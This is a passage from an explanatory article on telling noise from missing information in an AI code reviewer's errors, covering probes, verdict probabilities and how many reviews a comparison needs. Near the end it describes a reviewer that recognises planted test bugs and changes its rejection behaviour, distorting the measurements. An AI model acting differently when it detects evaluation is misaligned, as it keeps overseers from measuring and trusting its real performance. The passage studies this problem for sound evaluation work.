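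More reasoning doesn't always make choices more consistent, either. It reduced preference reversals in four frontier models but strengthened the position effect in four small ones. In both cases the prompts contained all the relevant facts, so the extra reasoning could only affect how the models used them. A reviewer that reasons for longer without opening another file may also only be changing how it uses the information it already has.

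### Internal scores and probes

With an open-weight model, the engineer can read the probability of each verdict directly instead of estimating it from repeated samples. Suppose two reviewers each reject 51.8% of faulty changes. One gives "reject" a probability of 51.8% on every faulty change, while the other gives it 98% on half of them and 5.6% on the rest. The first reviewer's errors come from randomly sampling the verdict. The second consistently misjudges particular changes, which looks more like missing information, although it could also reflect indifference to certain kinds of bug. The probabilities alone can't distinguish these two explanations, because a gap between the probabilities of two verdicts can reflect either what the reviewer believes or what it values.

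A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts the state from the network's internal activity. If a probe detects 90% of faulty changes but the reviewer rejects only 51.8%, then the reviewer accepts at least 38.2% of all faulty changes even though the probe detects the fault. Reading more code might not help with those changes, because the information is already inside the network.

The reviewer still may not have "known" about the bugs in the way a noisy-utility agent does. Yamin and colleagues note that many probes require labelled examples, which add outside information and make it harder to treat the results as the model's own beliefs. A probe could learn to combine clues that the reviewer never combines. Altering the activity that the probe reads and checking whether the verdict changes would provide stronger evidence.

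Their own test is whether the true state helps to predict decisions once the stated probability is taken into account. It needs no access to the network, but passing it proves little, since an agent that chose and reported at random would also pass.

### How many reviews the comparison needs

When the share of sound changes rises from 50% to 60%, a noisy-utility agent with fixed values and noise should still reject 73.1% of faulty changes, whereas the limited-information agent should reject only 51.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the engineer needs about

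(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.731 × 0.269 + 0.518 × 0.482)/(0.731 − 0.518)²,

or 77 independent faulty changes in each group. That means reviewing about 154 changes in the even-odds batch and 193 in the other. Smaller effects need far more data. An agent with evidence of fixed quality, as in signal detection theory, should reject 61.3% of faulty changes in the second batch, and telling that from 73.1% takes about 245 faulty changes per group.

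Sampling one prompt 77 times is not a substitute. The answers would show how the reviewer treats one bug, which could be unusually easy or hard to find. If the engineer samples each of several prompts m times, the effective number of trials is the total number of answers divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. For the reviewer with rejection probabilities of 98% and 5.6%, ρ is about 0.85. Ten faulty changes sampled eight times each would give 80 answers but only about as much information as 11 or 12 independent trials. Even a thousand samples of each change wouldn't raise that above 12. Repeated samples would count as independent trials only if the reviewer had the same rejection probability on every faulty change, and the engineer can't assume that in advance. Nor do 77 copies of one bug with different variable names amount to 77 independent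 trials.

A larger sample also won't help if the reviewer behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a limited-information reviewer recognises 44% of the planted bugs in the second batch as tests and rejects all of those changes. Its rejection rate would rise from 51.8% to about 73%, the rate the noisy-utility model predicts. A noisy-utility reviewer could also look like a limited-information one. Suppose it recognises half of the faulty changes as tests in the even-odds batch but none in the other, and rejects 95% of those it recognises. Its rejection rate would fall from 84% to 73%, which the engineer could mistake for a response to the odds.

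Recognising a test can also change the reviewer's beliefs about the code, because a code change that looks like part of a test is more likely to contain a planted bug. A limited-information agent might therefore sensibly disregard the stated odds. The engineer can reduce this problem by using real bugs that developers found later, mixing them with ordinary work and keeping the prompts identical except for the odds. The model might still have seen those bugs in training, in which case its answers would show what it remembers instead of what it can find out.
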